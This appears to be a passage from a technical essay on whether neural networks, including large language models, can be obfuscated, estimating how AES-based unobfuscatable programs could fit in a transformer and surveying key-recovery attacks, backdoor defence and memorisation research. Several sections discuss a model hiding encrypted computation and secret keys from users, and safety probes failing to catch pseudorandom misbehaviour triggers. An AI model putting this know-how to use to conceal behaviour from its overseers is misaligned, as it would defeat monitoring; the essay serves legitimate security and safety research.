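The unobfuscatable family doesn't need this additional power in theory, but a real model has a fixed number of layers and could use written steps to complete a calculation too deep for those layers. The steps would have to stay hidden from users, because if they contained decrypted bits, a user with black-box access could read α from them.

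### How large the network would be

This estimate uses k = 128 and AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, as the pseudorandom function. AES turns a 128-bit block into another under a secret key, and the first bit of the result can serve as f_K(r). The checker then has to contain the following copies of AES.

| Part of the checker | AES copies |
|---|---|
| Encrypting a bit of α | 1 |
| Gate function: two decryptions and one encryption | 3 |
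| Final test: 128 decryptions | 128 |
| Computing r from the query | 3 |
| Total | 135 |

The last part needs three copies because a gate query has 262 bits, which are padded to fill three 128-bit blocks. A standard way to turn three blocks into one is to encrypt the first, XOR the result with the second, encrypt again, and repeat with the third. The same three copies can also encrypt α's bits, since a query never calls both functions.

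*'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits*, by Archer, Arribas Abril and colleagues, lists an AES-128 circuit with 6,400 AND, 28,176 XOR and 2,087 NOT gates, or 36,663 in total. With 135 copies, the checker would have about 4.9 million gates. Some of the gates in each copy derive the keys for the ten rounds of AES from the main key. If the checker's key is fixed, the designer could store these round keys in advance. An older collection, *(Bristol Format) Circuits of Basic Functions Suitable For MPC and FHE*, lists an AES circuit for this case with 5,440 AND, 20,325 XOR and 1,927 NOT gates. That reduces the total to about 3.7 million gates, or 6.2 million ReLU units plus relays. The rest of the program, which compares strings and returns stored ones, adds comparatively little.

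Depth is more of a problem. Archer and colleagues give a depth of 60 for AES-128, but they count only AND gates, so a gate-by-gate translation would need more than 60 layers for one AES call. Shamir describes a much shallower design based on corner functions, which are single ReLU units that output 1 on one combination of bits and 0 on all others. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) is 1 only on 101. A network with one hidden layer can compute any function of a few bits by adding up corner functions.

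The main component of AES is the S-box, a fixed table that replaces each byte with another. Each of its eight output bits is 1 for exactly 128 of the 256 possible bytes, so the S-box takes 8 × 128 = 1,024 units in one layer. In nine of the ten rounds, AES then mixes the bytes, and each new bit is the XOR of five or seven old ones. Corner functions can also compute this in one layer, with 16 or 64 units per bit. XORing a bit with a fixed key bit adds no units or layers, because it either flips the bit or leaves it unchanged. One AES call therefore takes 10 + 9 = 19 hidden layers and about 203,000 units.

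With this design, 135 copies contain about 27 million units and at most 274 million nonzero weights and constants. Those weights and constants would make up less than 0.03 percent of a trillion-parameter model such as Mistral's Large 4.

This count ignores weights that are zero, which model files usually store too. If the network handled all 128 ciphertexts of the final test at one position, the full weight matrices for that test alone would have about 850 billion entries, almost all of them zero. A transformer avoids this because it uses the same weights at every position. It could place one ciphertext at each of 128 positions and decrypt them all with a single copy of AES, whose matrices have about 52 million entries.

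The longest calculation is for a gate query, which needs three AES calls in a row to compute r and a fourth to encrypt the result. These four calls take 76 hidden layers, or about 80 with the XOR operations in between. Processing the query's three blocks in parallel and then encrypting their combination would need one more copy of AES but only three calls in a row, or about 60 layers.

Each transformer layer has one hidden layer of feedforward units. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in 2025, has 61 layers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 126. The faster version of the checker would use nearly all of Kimi K2's layers but only a tiny share of its parameters. Depth would therefore become a constraint before size, unless the model could spread the calculation over several hidden output steps.

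*Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Shamir's talk, builds AES networks of this kind. In the benchmarks from its code release, a protected AES network took 6.18 milliseconds to process 512 blocks, while Llama 3.1 8B took 1.79 seconds for 2,048 tokens, which the release treats as an equivalent amount of data. So the cipher would add little to the running time of even a small language model.

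Others have also placed cryptographic functions in networks by hand. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra connected image classifiers to a circuit that verifies digital signatures. They followed a theoretical construction that Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir published in 2022. Shamir points out that the 2022 construction allowed only zeros and ones as inputs.

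### Queries between 0 and 1

Many networks, including those built from ReLU gates, accept any number as an input, such as 0.3 or −7. This affects the impossibility proof because the simulator in the VBB definition can submit the same queries as any user. If queries with such numbers reveal the secret, the simulator can find it too, and the network no longer belongs to an unobfuscatable family.

The lookup program is an extreme case. With the toy secret α = 1011, its test for α is a corner function:

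ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2).

Shamir describes a fast way to find α when users can submit any number. The user sets every input to 0.5, then adds n, the number of inputs, to one input at a time. Here the query (4.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives 3, so the first bit of α is 1. The query (0.5, 4.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives 0, because the sum inside the unit is −5, so the second bit is 0. Four queries determine α here, and 128 queries determine it at k = 128, where searching through 2^128 strings would be infeasible.

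Once users have α, the additional lookup program gives them the checker and all its keys. So if a designer translates Barak and colleagues' family into a network in this simple way, and users can submit any number, the family becomes exactly learnable with queries and therefore trivial to obfuscate.

The cipher leaks as well, so hiding the lookup program better would not be enough. AES first XORs each input bit x with a key bit κ, which the network computes as |x − κ| using the formula above. An attacker submits a small positive number ε in place of x, and then −ε. If κ = 0, the result is ε both times, and the two final outputs agree. If κ = 1, the results are 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the final outputs will usually differ. Repeating this for all 128 bits reveals the key. Gerault and colleagues report that their attack succeeded every time on the full AES-128.

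Restricting the inputs to the range from 0 to 1 blocks this test but not a related one that targets the S-box. When the attacker slightly changes the S-box's input, the output bits that are 1 change and those that are 0 stay the same. The S-box returns eight zeros for only one byte, 01010010. The attacker can try different input bytes until small changes no longer affect the final output. She then knows that the input byte combined with the key byte is 01010010, which gives her the key byte. She has to try at most 256 values for each of the 16 bytes, or 4,096 in total.

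Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, also reports recovering keys from such networks in every case, in tests with 1,000 random keys for AES-128, AES-192 and AES-256. Kim and Lee (2026), however, write in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* that the known attacks reach only the first round key, which is the whole key for AES-128 but only half of it for AES-256. They recover the other half, the second round key, with about 2^39 queries.

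### The repair

Gerault and colleagues also found a way to make any network that computes a cryptographic function safe against such queries. Shamir explains that the repair has three parts.

1. **Rounding.** A function called STEP turns inputs below about 1/3 into 0 and inputs above about 2/3 into 1. In between, it rises in a straight line, because a ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump from 0 to 1.
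2. **A mask.** A second function measures whether any input is in this uncertain middle range. It is 0 if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and at least 1 if any input lies between 1/3 and 2/3.
3. **Suppression.** The network limits each output of the original function to the range from 0 to 1, subtracts the mask, and replaces negative results with 0.

In symbols, if F is the original network, x the list of inputs and M the mask, each output is

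ReLU(STEP(F(STEP(x))) − M(x)).

If x consists of bits, the rounding changes nothing and the mask is 0, so the output is correct. If any input is in the uncertain range, F may receive numbers that are not bits and produce a revealing result, but the mask reduces every output to 0. In all other cases, F receives only bits, so a user could predict the answer by rounding the inputs, submitting them as an ordinary query and subtracting the mask, which contains no secret, from the result.

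So users could work out the answer to any query with arbitrary numbers from at most one query with bits. The simulator gains nothing from being able to query arbitrary numbers, and the impossibility proof applies again, provided the designer protects the entire combined program, including the lookup programs. The repair adds a constant number of layers and a number of units proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. The checker's longest query has about 16,500 bits, so six extra units per bit would add about 100,000 units to the 27 million.

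The security proof assumes exact arithmetic with real numbers, but computers round their results. Kim and Lee found an input value that the protected network fails to turn into a bit, and used it to recover the AES-128 key in 128 queries. Such a value exists in all four number formats they tested, from 16 to 64 bits, so higher precision doesn't solve the problem.

Rounding can cause errors when the input is large. One can write STEP(x) as 3 × (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)), which should equal 1 for x = 3,000,000. In the common 32-bit format, numbers of this size are multiples of 0.25, so the computer rounds the two terms to 2,999,999.75 and 2,999,999.25, and the result is 1.5.

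Kim and Lee block their attack by forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding step. They leave open whether anyone can prove the whole construction secure in finite precision.

A designer can avoid the problem in networks that accept only a fixed list of input values. If an image classifier receives each pixel as a whole number v from 0 to 255, then ReLU(v − 127) − ReLU(v − 128) is exactly 0 for values up to 127 and exactly 1 from 128 on, so there is no uncertain range to mask. Users of a hosted language model have even less room for such attacks, because they submit tokens and cannot submit anything halfway between two of them.

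## Could gradient training produce it?

A designer who sets the weights by hand can put a member of the 2001 family into a network of ordinary size. Developers instead set weights by training, and no known theorem establishes whether training from an ordinary random start ever produces such a network. The answer depends on what counts as training and on whether the training data contain secrets that users cannot find by queries.

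An impossibility result for one class of programs also holds for every larger class that contains it, which is how the 2001 theorem extends to the class of all neural networks. The result need not hold for smaller classes. For example, single units that compute a weighted sum are neural networks, but they are trivial to obfuscate. Trained networks are also a smaller class, so the theorem does not settle whether they can all be obfuscated.

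Barak and colleagues suggest that "syntactic or functional restrictions may offer a more fruitful avenue" than limits on computing power. A syntactic restriction limits how a program is written, and a functional one limits what it computes. Gradient training would be a functional restriction if it could find only some of the functions a network can represent.

A simulator could have any single trained network hard-coded, so we have to consider a developer who runs the same training recipe many times. The runs can differ in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, and in the data, which may contain different names, numbers or keys. Some of this randomness would have to serve as α, β and K.

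It also makes sense to require security only for typical runs. It is extremely unlikely, but possible, that a random start already contains a member of the 2001 family in a part of the network that training leaves unchanged. A definition that covers every possible outcome would therefore count the whole recipe as unobfuscatable. *On White-Box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (Saxena and Wyseur, 2008) avoids this problem by requiring protection only for a randomly selected key. Rare outcomes still matter unless their probability is negligible. If one run in a hundred produced a member of the family, an attacker with the code would know a hidden bit in those runs, while a simulator could only guess it. The attacker's overall success rate would be half a percentage point higher than the simulator's, which is far more than the definition allows.

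### What counts as a trained network

People can mean at least three things when they ask what training can produce:

- **An engineered start.** The developer designs the architecture and the starting weights for the purpose, and gradient training takes over from there.
- **A standard start with chosen data.** The starting weights are random in the usual way, but the developer can compose the examples freely.
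- **A standard start with natural data.** The starting weights are random, and the examples are text, photographs or recordings that people made for other reasons.

Gradient training can trivially produce a network that no obfuscator can protect if the developer engineers the starting weights. She draws the keys, builds a member of the 2001 family by hand, and uses it as the starting network. She then labels every training example with that network's own output. With squared error, the loss and its gradient are both zero on every example, so training leaves the weights unchanged.

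*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) excludes this trick by fixing the starting weights before drawing a secret function from some distribution. The training program then has to learn the function from examples.

### What an engineered start can do

Abbe and Sandon study stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in which each step uses the gradient on a single random example. Suppose some algorithm, of any kind, can learn a class of secret functions from n-bit inputs to 0 or 1, using polynomial time and a polynomial number of examples, and then predict 90 percent of new answers correctly. Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD can then train some network of polynomial size to an accuracy of 90 percent minus an amount that vanishes as n grows. The network's starting weights can be computed in polynomial time.

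Their network works like a computer that keeps its memory in its weights. When SGD processes an example, the gradient changes the weights as the emulated algorithm would change its memory. If the algorithm needs randomness, it can use random bits added to each example in the theorem's setup. For any fixed limit, such as n³ examples and n³ steps per example, a single initialization lets the network emulate a general procedure that learns whatever is learnable within that limit, so the initialization doesn't have to be tailored to the distribution of functions.

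The construction also still works if each weight is off by up to 1/(n²t) after every step, where t is the number of examples. For n = 100 and t = 10,000, this tolerance is 10^−8.

The theorem covers any distribution of inputs, whether uniform or concentrated on a few strings, that is independent of the secret function. This condition matters for the 2001 family. At k = 128, inputs drawn without regard to α will practically never include α, so every example of the lookup program shows an answer of all zeros. A learner that always predicts zeros is then almost perfectly accurate, which is enough to satisfy the theorem. The learner could see that α leads to β only if the distribution favoured α, but α is part of the secret, so that distribution would violate the condition. Abbe and Sandon's method may well extend to such data, since an emulated algorithm could store α when it appears, but their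 theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### What full-batch training loses

SGD loses this universal power if each step averages the gradient over all possible examples (full-batch gradient descent). The standard example is a parity function, which returns 1 if a hidden subset S of the n input positions contains an odd number of ones. If n = 4 and S contains the first and second positions, the function returns 1 on the input 1011, because the first bit is 1 and the second is 0.

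Parities are easy to learn by algebra. Each example gives one linear equation, modulo 2, about which positions belong to S, and slightly more than n random examples are usually enough to solve the system. Gradient descent instead relies on whether a small change to the network makes its answers agree better with the labels on average. But any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a network that computes the parity of a nearly correct subset is no more accurate than one that guesses, and its average agreement with the labels doesn't show that the subset is nearly correct.

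Abbe and Sandon measure this property with a quantity they call cross-predictability. With answers written as +1 and −1, it is

CP = E_{F,F′} [(E_X [F(X) · F′(X)])²].

Here F and F′ are two functions drawn independently from the distribution, and X is a random input. The inner average is 1 if F and F′ always agree, −1 if they never do, and 0 if they agree on half of the inputs. For parities on n bits, the inner average is 0 unless F and F′ use the same subset of bits, so CP = 2^−n. For parities of exactly d positions, CP is 1 divided by the number of subsets of size d. With n = 100, that is 1/161,700 for d = 3 but about 10^−29 for d = 50. Abbe and Sandon show that full-batch training with a little noise can learn random parities of d positions only if d stays constant as n grows.

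More generally, suppose that each step averages over m fresh examples and adds random noise of size σ to the weights. Whatever the architecture and the starting weights, Abbe and Sandon prove that

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ) · (1/m + CP)^(1/4).

J, the "junk flow", is the total distance that the averaged gradients would move the weights if the labels were coin tosses. It is at most polynomial if the network and the training run are polynomial in size. With huge batches and a tiny CP, the second term disappears and the network can only guess. With m = 1, the bound does not limit accuracy, and it can't, because SGD can learn parities from an engineered start.

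The bound describes what happens as n grows and doesn't constrain a realistic training run. For a network with a billion weights, trained for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 with derivatives limited to the range from −1 to 1, the general limit on J is about 3.2 million. If σ is 0.001, each batch would need about 10^46 examples for the bound to keep the accuracy below 51 percent.

*The subset parity learning problem*, an essay for AI safety researchers, explains the result in plain terms but overstates it. It claims that gradient training fails on parities for every architecture, initialization and batch size, but Abbe and Sandon give a network that learns them by SGD on single examples. The essay's argument applies to methods that use only averages over many examples and have some noise in their updates.

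Standard random initialization seems to remove much of the power of an engineered one. If all the starting weights are independent random numbers, the network treats the input positions alike, so training that fails to learn the parity of a random subset of inputs must also fail on a particular subset of typical size. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, saw such a failure in a small experiment. Their network memorised the parities of its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. In the later paper, they prove that SGD cannot learn parities with enough noise added to the starting weights and to each step. They also conjecture that, from a random start, training fails even without added noise on any function that is practically uncorrelated with the functions random networks compute.

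Parities are trivial to obfuscate, though, because a user can learn them exactly with queries. Submitting n inputs that each contain a single 1 reveals which positions belong to S. The lower bound shows that gradient training from a random start can miss functions that are simple by other standards, which makes it more plausible that trained networks form a restricted class. It doesn't establish whether the unobfuscatable functions lie outside that class.

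### When the trainer is also a query learner

An argument for the opposite conclusion, that trained networks can be obfuscated, starts from the remark by Barak and colleagues that classes that are exactly learnable with queries are trivially obfuscatable. They did not apply it to training, so what follows is an inference from their remark. It needs three premises:

1. Anyone can run the training program. The developer may keep the random seed to herself only if it makes no difference to the function that the network ends up computing.
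2. Every training example is an input that a user could also submit, together with the target function's answer to it.
3. The trained network computes the target function exactly, on every input.

Suppose a user has black-box access to a trained network that meets these conditions. She draws inputs in the same way as the developer, submits them, and records the outputs. By the third premise, these are the target function's outputs, so she now has the same kind of training set as the developer. She runs the training program on it and gets another network that computes the target function exactly. The training program has therefore acted as a query learner.

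The obfuscator can do the same and publish the retrained network. It made this network from answers alone, so a simulator could have obtained everything the network contains. A recipe that satisfies all three premises therefore has at most a negligible probability of producing the 2001 family, however large the networks are.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, found a similar connection between learning and hidden behaviour. They study a game in which an attacker picks a function from a given class and then receives a random input, called the trigger. The attacker must produce an altered function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on almost all other inputs. A defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger,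 and must tell which.

The defender can win if an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from random examples. She learns the function from a moderate number of examples, which are unlikely to include any of the altered answers, and uses the result to predict the answer on her input. If the prediction differs from the function's actual answer, she flags the input. But Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming indistinguishability obfuscation and a suitable kind of pseudorandom function. The attacker can use the obfuscator to hide the alteration.

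Christiano and colleagues also found that a class can be defended without learning it. A decision tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the input and returns the value at the end of the path. For polynomial-size trees on uniformly random inputs, they give a defence that examines the tree itself, without having to learn it, and takes no longer than running one tree. Defence is a different task from obfuscation, but this result lends some support to Barak and colleagues' suspicion that restricting the form of programs can help.

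### Training is rarely exact

Real training violates the third premise. An image classifier mislabels some photographs, and text usually has no target function because the same opening words can continue in many ways. If the developer's network labels a cat as a dog, a user who queries it gets "dog" where the developer had "cat", so the user would train a slightly different network even with the same program and seed.

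The user may still be able to get an approximate copy. Saxena and Wyseur call a family learnable if an efficient algorithm with black-box access can produce an exact copy, and approximately learnable if it can produce a copy that is right on a random input. Both definitions require the algorithm to succeed only with a probability of at least 1 divided by some polynomial.

By this loose standard, even the 2001 family is approximately learnable. A program that always returns zeros is right whenever the selector picks one of the lookup programs, unless the input is α. Yet no obfuscator can protect the family. So even if users can learn trained networks approximately, it doesn't follow that an exact obfuscator exists for them.

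Approximate learning provides an approximate obfuscator, because the developer can train a copy on the original network's answers and publish the copy instead. The copy reveals nothing that queries to the original would not, but it may behave differently on some inputs. How closely it matches the original and where it errs determine both whether it is acceptable and whether users could copy the original themselves through queries.

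Saxena and Wyseur prove a partial converse for the strictest security notion they consider, which requires the simulator to produce a program that no efficient observer can tell apart from the obfuscated one. If an obfuscator meets this standard for a family of programs, the family must be approximately learnable, because the simulator's program is itself an approximate copy. A developer whose networks can't be copied even approximately can therefore get only a weaker guarantee, such as the one-bit condition of Barak and colleagues.

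### Secret seeds

If the data and the seed are both public, anyone can repeat the training run, so nothing is left to hide. A developer who keeps the seed secret may end up with a network that others cannot reproduce exactly, even from the same data.

Suppose a single unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the target is 3x₁, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. (In a photograph, x₂ might be a corner pixel that is always black.) The gradient for w₂ is proportional to x₂, so it is always zero during training. If the weights start at 0.2 and −0.7, training moves them to 3 and −0.7. Another run that starts at 0.5 and 0.4 ends at 3 and 0.4. The two trained units give the same output on every training example but different outputs whenever x₂ is not zero.

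Here the user can find the leftover weight with one query, by setting x₁ to 0 and x₂ to 1. In a large network, traces of the starting weights may be much harder to recover, so the class may not be exactly learnable. But that alone wouldn't make the class unobfuscatable. A seed supplies unpredictable numbers, and there is no reason to expect leftover numbers to form the matching parts of the 2001 family.

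A designer could arrange them by engineering the network's initialization. Abbe and Sandon's network emulates an algorithm that receives random bits with its examples. The algorithm could store some of these bits as α, β and K, and compute the corresponding member of the family on inputs that begin with a special prefix. If the developer then deleted the training examples, the network would hold the only copy of these bits. Their theorem doesn't guarantee this behavior, since it covers only average accuracy on the training distribution, but the example shows how a secret could originate in the randomness of training.

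### Secrets in the training data

Data can carry secrets far more directly, which violates the second premise. Suppose a developer wants a network to learn the 2001 family with the toy secrets α = 1011 and β = 0110 and the key K = 1001. She might include examples like these.

| Training example | Information it contains |
|---|---|
| Lookup: 1011 → 0110 | α and β |
| Lookup: 0010 → 0000, and many others like it | The answer on all other inputs |
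| Key: 1001 | K |
| With key 0101, f(1110) = 0, and many others with different keys | How to compute f from a key |
| Gate: (0110, 0), (1101, 1), AND → (0011, 0), and many others | When to use the stored key |

She would add examples for the encrypted bits of α and for the final test. The data would then contain everything needed to determine the finished program, and an ordinary programmer who read the data could write it.

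A user could not build the same training set at realistic sizes, because queries reveal neither α nor K. If she ran the developer's training program on the answers to her queries, she would not get the developer's network. The query-learner argument therefore does not apply when the training data depend on a secret in this way.

Gradient training might not turn such data into a working member of the family. If the lookup part of the network has a million gates and the gate function errs once in ten thousand queries, the probability that every answer is right is about e^−100, or 4 × 10^−44. Unless the attacker can correct errors along the way, the network would have to err on no more than about one query in a million.

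The secrets must also be hard to find by querying the network. A program written by hand returns zeros even if 127 of the 128 bits are correct, but training tends to produce gradual responses. If a network output a confidence score proportional to the number of bits that match α, a user could find α in 129 queries by submitting any string, then flipping one bit at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls. The network might also print the key when asked, since the key appeared in its training data. In either case, the simulator could find the secrets too, and the network would not belong to an unobfuscatable family.

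Natural data may well contain the equivalent of the lookup example. A model that has memorised a document might continue it only when given a long, exact quotation from its beginning. The quotation then acts as α and the continuation as β. But there is no reason to expect ordinary collections of text and photographs to include thousands of gate queries encrypted under one secret key, together with a test for that same β. A developer who chose the training data could include all of this.

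### Ciphers that nobody can learn from answers

If f_K is pseudorandom, no efficient learner can work out the function from its inputs and outputs alone, so the developer in this example has to write the key into the data.

Suppose a network trained on a million pairs of r and f_K(r) predicts the output bit on new inputs with 51 percent accuracy. Someone could then use the same training program to test whether an unknown function is f_K or completely random, by training a network on a million of the function's answers and testing it on 100,000 new inputs. About 51,000 predictions would be correct for f_K, but only about 50,000 for a random function, because its new answers are unrelated to the ones used in training. The standard deviation in the random case is 158, so a gap of 1,000 is more than six standard deviations, and the test reliably tells the two functions apart. No efficient test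 can do this if f_K is pseudorandom, so no network trained this way can reach 51 percent accuracy.

The reasoning holds for any architecture, batch size and starting weights, provided that nobody used K to choose them. It also covers learners that choose their own inputs. Barak and colleagues use pseudorandom functions as their example of programs that are hard to learn from queries, even approximately. The result is much stronger in this respect than the one for parities, where algebra succeeds and only certain kinds of gradient training fail. But it rests on the unproved assumption that pseudorandom functions exist, while the parity result needs no assumption.

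The result excludes only learning somebody else's key from answers. A network could still store a key that appears in its data, as in the table above. It could also compute a pseudorandom function with its own key, taken from its random starting weights. If that function acted only on inputs outside the training set, it would neither raise nor lower the training loss, so gradient descent would not particularly favour building it.

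Natural data are very different from parities and ciphers. In their earlier paper, Abbe and Sandon say they believe that the labels people care about for images and sounds do not have low cross-predictability. For example, the objects in a picture are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to respond slightly to the colour of that pixel, and training can build on this response. Abbe and Sandon's lower bounds therefore put no obvious limit on what networks can learn from photographs.

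Parities offer no such intermediate steps. *The subset parity learning problem* describes this as a lack of incremental pathways and notes that a richer set of examples might supply them. For a cipher, a developer could provide exercises for each small operation, such as looking up a byte in the AES S-box or computing the XOR of two bits, and then exercises that combine them. The lower bounds do not apply to such a curriculum if the key is part of the data, but that does not guarantee that training would succeed.

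### Stronger definitions, and fewer parts to produce

The only known way for a trained network to defeat every obfuscator is to contain all the coordinated parts of the 2001 family or one of its later variants. It would need much less if developers required obfuscators to meet a stronger condition than the one-bit condition of Barak and colleagues.

Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, consider attackers who already have additional information when they receive the obfuscated program. Security must hold for a randomly drawn program, and the simulator gets the same information. They prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all circuits, no program family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy can be obfuscated this securely. Roughly, a family has super-polynomial pseudo-entropy if, to an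 efficient observer, a program's answers seem to contain more random bits than any polynomial in its size.

All families of pseudorandom functions have this property, including ordinary ones that nobody designed to be unobfuscatable. The attacker's information need depend only on the public description of the family, not on the particular program. A trained network that computed a pseudorandom function with a secret key would therefore be unobfuscatable in this stronger sense, even without a lookup program or a checker.

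Even here, leftover starting weights would not be enough. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each contains at most 16 billion random bits, which is a polynomial amount. To appear to contain more, it would still have to do some real cryptography, stretching those bits as a pseudorandom function stretches a 128-bit key.

Saxena and Wyseur show a related result. For every family of programs that is not even approximately learnable, one can devise a cryptographic scheme that is secure while attackers can only query the program, but insecure once they hold any obfuscated version of it. These schemes are contrived, and their insecurity comes from how they use the program. A developer who wants to protect a trained network in one particular application may therefore be able to get stronger protection than this general result suggests.

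### Would gradient descent invent cryptography?

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) quotes a common objection to arguments of this kind: "SGD is not a cryptographer." There are good reasons for this objection. Gradient descent makes small changes that each reduce the loss, but a partial cipher usually predicts ciphertexts no better than no cipher at all. The gate function is useless to the attacker until it works almost perfectly, and hardly any examples in natural data would reward a network for having one.

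But a network trained on text would not have to invent the components, because textbooks and public code describe them in detail. *The subset parity learning problem* points out that an advanced language model might solve the parity problem by applying mathematics it has read about, even though gradient updates on examples of parities would never have taught it the answer. A model that can follow the published description of AES could encrypt a block under a key it has memorised. It would still need a secret key that no query reveals, and would have to carry out the steps without showing them to the user. The objection is strongest for networks trained only on photographs, and weaker for large language models, especially if somebody chooses the training data.

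Haralambiev conjectures that safety training can unintentionally push a model towards cryptographic complexity by rewarding it for coherent justifications of its behaviour. The paper does not show that this happens. Its hardness theorem assumes that a pseudorandom function determines when the model misbehaves, and Haralambiev lists the actual complexity of such behaviour as an open question. Even if the conjecture were true, it would mainly concern how well training can hide a function. Training could hide a function well in a network that still lacks any functionality like that of the 2001 family, which no obfuscator can hide.

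## What have trained networks been shown to compute?

Trained networks can easily store secrets as long as those in the 2001 family, and they can follow simple programs step by step, though with errors. There is less evidence that they can learn keyed encryption. Networks have learned to predict the output of several pseudorandom number generators and to imitate a few rounds of real ciphers, but in the experiments below, no network learned a full modern cipher without being given the key.

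### Stored secrets

At k = 128, the 2001 family has five 128-bit secrets (α, β, γ and the keys K and K′), or 640 bits in total.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much random data a language model can hold. They trained transformers on sequences of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model could improve its predictions only by storing the sequences. They counted the stored bits by measuring how much the trained model could compress the sequences. For example, a random string of 128 bits normally takes 128 bits to write down. If a trained model gives the string a probability of 1/2, anyone who has the model can write it down with a single bit, so the model must hold the other 127. As the training set grew, the total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

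At that rate, the 640 secret bits take up fewer than 200 parameters. Storing each parameter as a 32-bit number instead of a 16-bit one only slightly increased the average amount the models held, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Other set-ups give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for a family of transformers trained on random labels. Even at that rate, about 820 parameters would be enough.

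How much a network stores depends on its training as well as its capacity. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. The best one stored 2 bits per parameter, but some stored nothing measurable when they had to learn the largest set of random sequences in 16,000 training steps. One of them had learned what the random sequences look like in general but had memorised none of them.

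A network also has to learn a secret from few examples if the secret is rare in the data. Researchers test this with canaries, unique strings they plant in the training data and later try to get the model to repeat. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) studies canaries in fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. The model can show strong signs of memorisation after very few repetitions if the secret appears only in the desired output and the input gives no clue to it. The lookup program meets this condition, because nothing in α helps to predict β.

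A canary test shows that the right prompt brings out the secret, but not that all other prompts fail, which is also necessary to stop users from finding α by trial and error.

Capacity matters more for the variant by Alagic and colleagues, which replaces most of the checker with stored strings. If those strings took up a gigabyte, a network would need about 2.2 billion parameters to store them at 3.6 bits per parameter. Large language models have enough capacity for that, but they would have to memorise the strings without error.

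### Running a supplied program

Researchers test whether a language model can run a program by giving it code and an input and asking for the output. *CWM* (2025) describes an open-weights model that can also predict a program's trace, a line-by-line record of what the program does. On CruxEval, a benchmark of Python functions, more than 96 percent of the model's predicted observations and actions matched the real ones exactly. Writing out the trace before answering worked about as well as reasoning freely in words.

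A score of 96 percent is too low for long programs. If a model got each step right with probability 0.96, independently of the others, it would get an entire 100-step trace right only 1.7 percent of the time. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested models on 400 cases from real programs, asking for the exact output or for the program's state at certain points. It found gaps in what models can work out without running the code, but didn't show what goes wrong inside them.

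The checker only has to evaluate one gate per query, not run Python, which makes the attacker's task easier. A small network could memorize the 64 combinations of two hidden bits and an operation. The difficult part is the decryption before this step and the encryption after it.

The model would also have to do all this without writing a trace like those in *CWM*, because such a trace would show the user decrypted bits of α.

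### Predicting pseudorandom numbers

Some of the clearest experiments on hidden rules use pseudorandom number generators, programs that produce random-looking numbers from a short starting value. A linear congruential generator computes each number from the previous one:

x_{t+1} = (a · x_t + c) mod m.

With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a starting value of 1, the sequence is 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, and so on. Although it looks irregular, every fourth number starting from the first (1, 5, 9, 13) ends in 01 in binary. In general, when m is a power of two, the last bit repeats every 2 steps, the last two bits every 4 steps, and the last three every 8.

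In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on many such sequences and tested them on unseen values of a and c. For a fixed modulus m of up to 2^32, a two-layer model reached 100 percent accuracy once it had seen enough of a sequence. The number of earlier values it needed grew roughly as the fourth root of m, so raising m from 2^16 to 2^32 made the necessary context about 16 times as long.

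The researchers also worked out how a smaller model did this. Its accuracy jumped whenever the number of earlier values reached a power of two, because the model could then copy more of the final bits from the value that many steps back. When they blocked all but the strongest connection to earlier values, the model could still copy the final bits but could no longer predict the others. So it had learned a general rule for the family of generators, which it adapted to each new a and c using the earlier values.

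Tao and colleagues' models needed at least three layers to handle moduli missing from the training data, and succeeded for moduli up to 2^16. These models estimated the modulus from the largest number so far in the context. During training, they first learned to copy sequences short enough to repeat within the context. Later, they suddenly learned the arithmetic for longer sequences and, at the same time, became able to handle new moduli.

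Permuted congruential generators are harder to predict because they scramble the number and output only part of it. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025), transformers learned these too, with a modulus m of up to 2^22. To predict the main type studied in the paper with 90 percent accuracy, the models needed about √m/2 earlier outputs, or 1,024 at m = 2^22.

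NumPy, a widely used programming library, has a default generator of this type with m = 2^128. If the trend continued that far, a transformer would need 2^63 outputs, or about 9 × 10^18. That wouldn't make the generator secure, since a conventional attack cited by Tao and Barkeshli needs only 64 outputs. The attack assumes that the attacker knows a and m, and it can take 20,000 hours of processor time.

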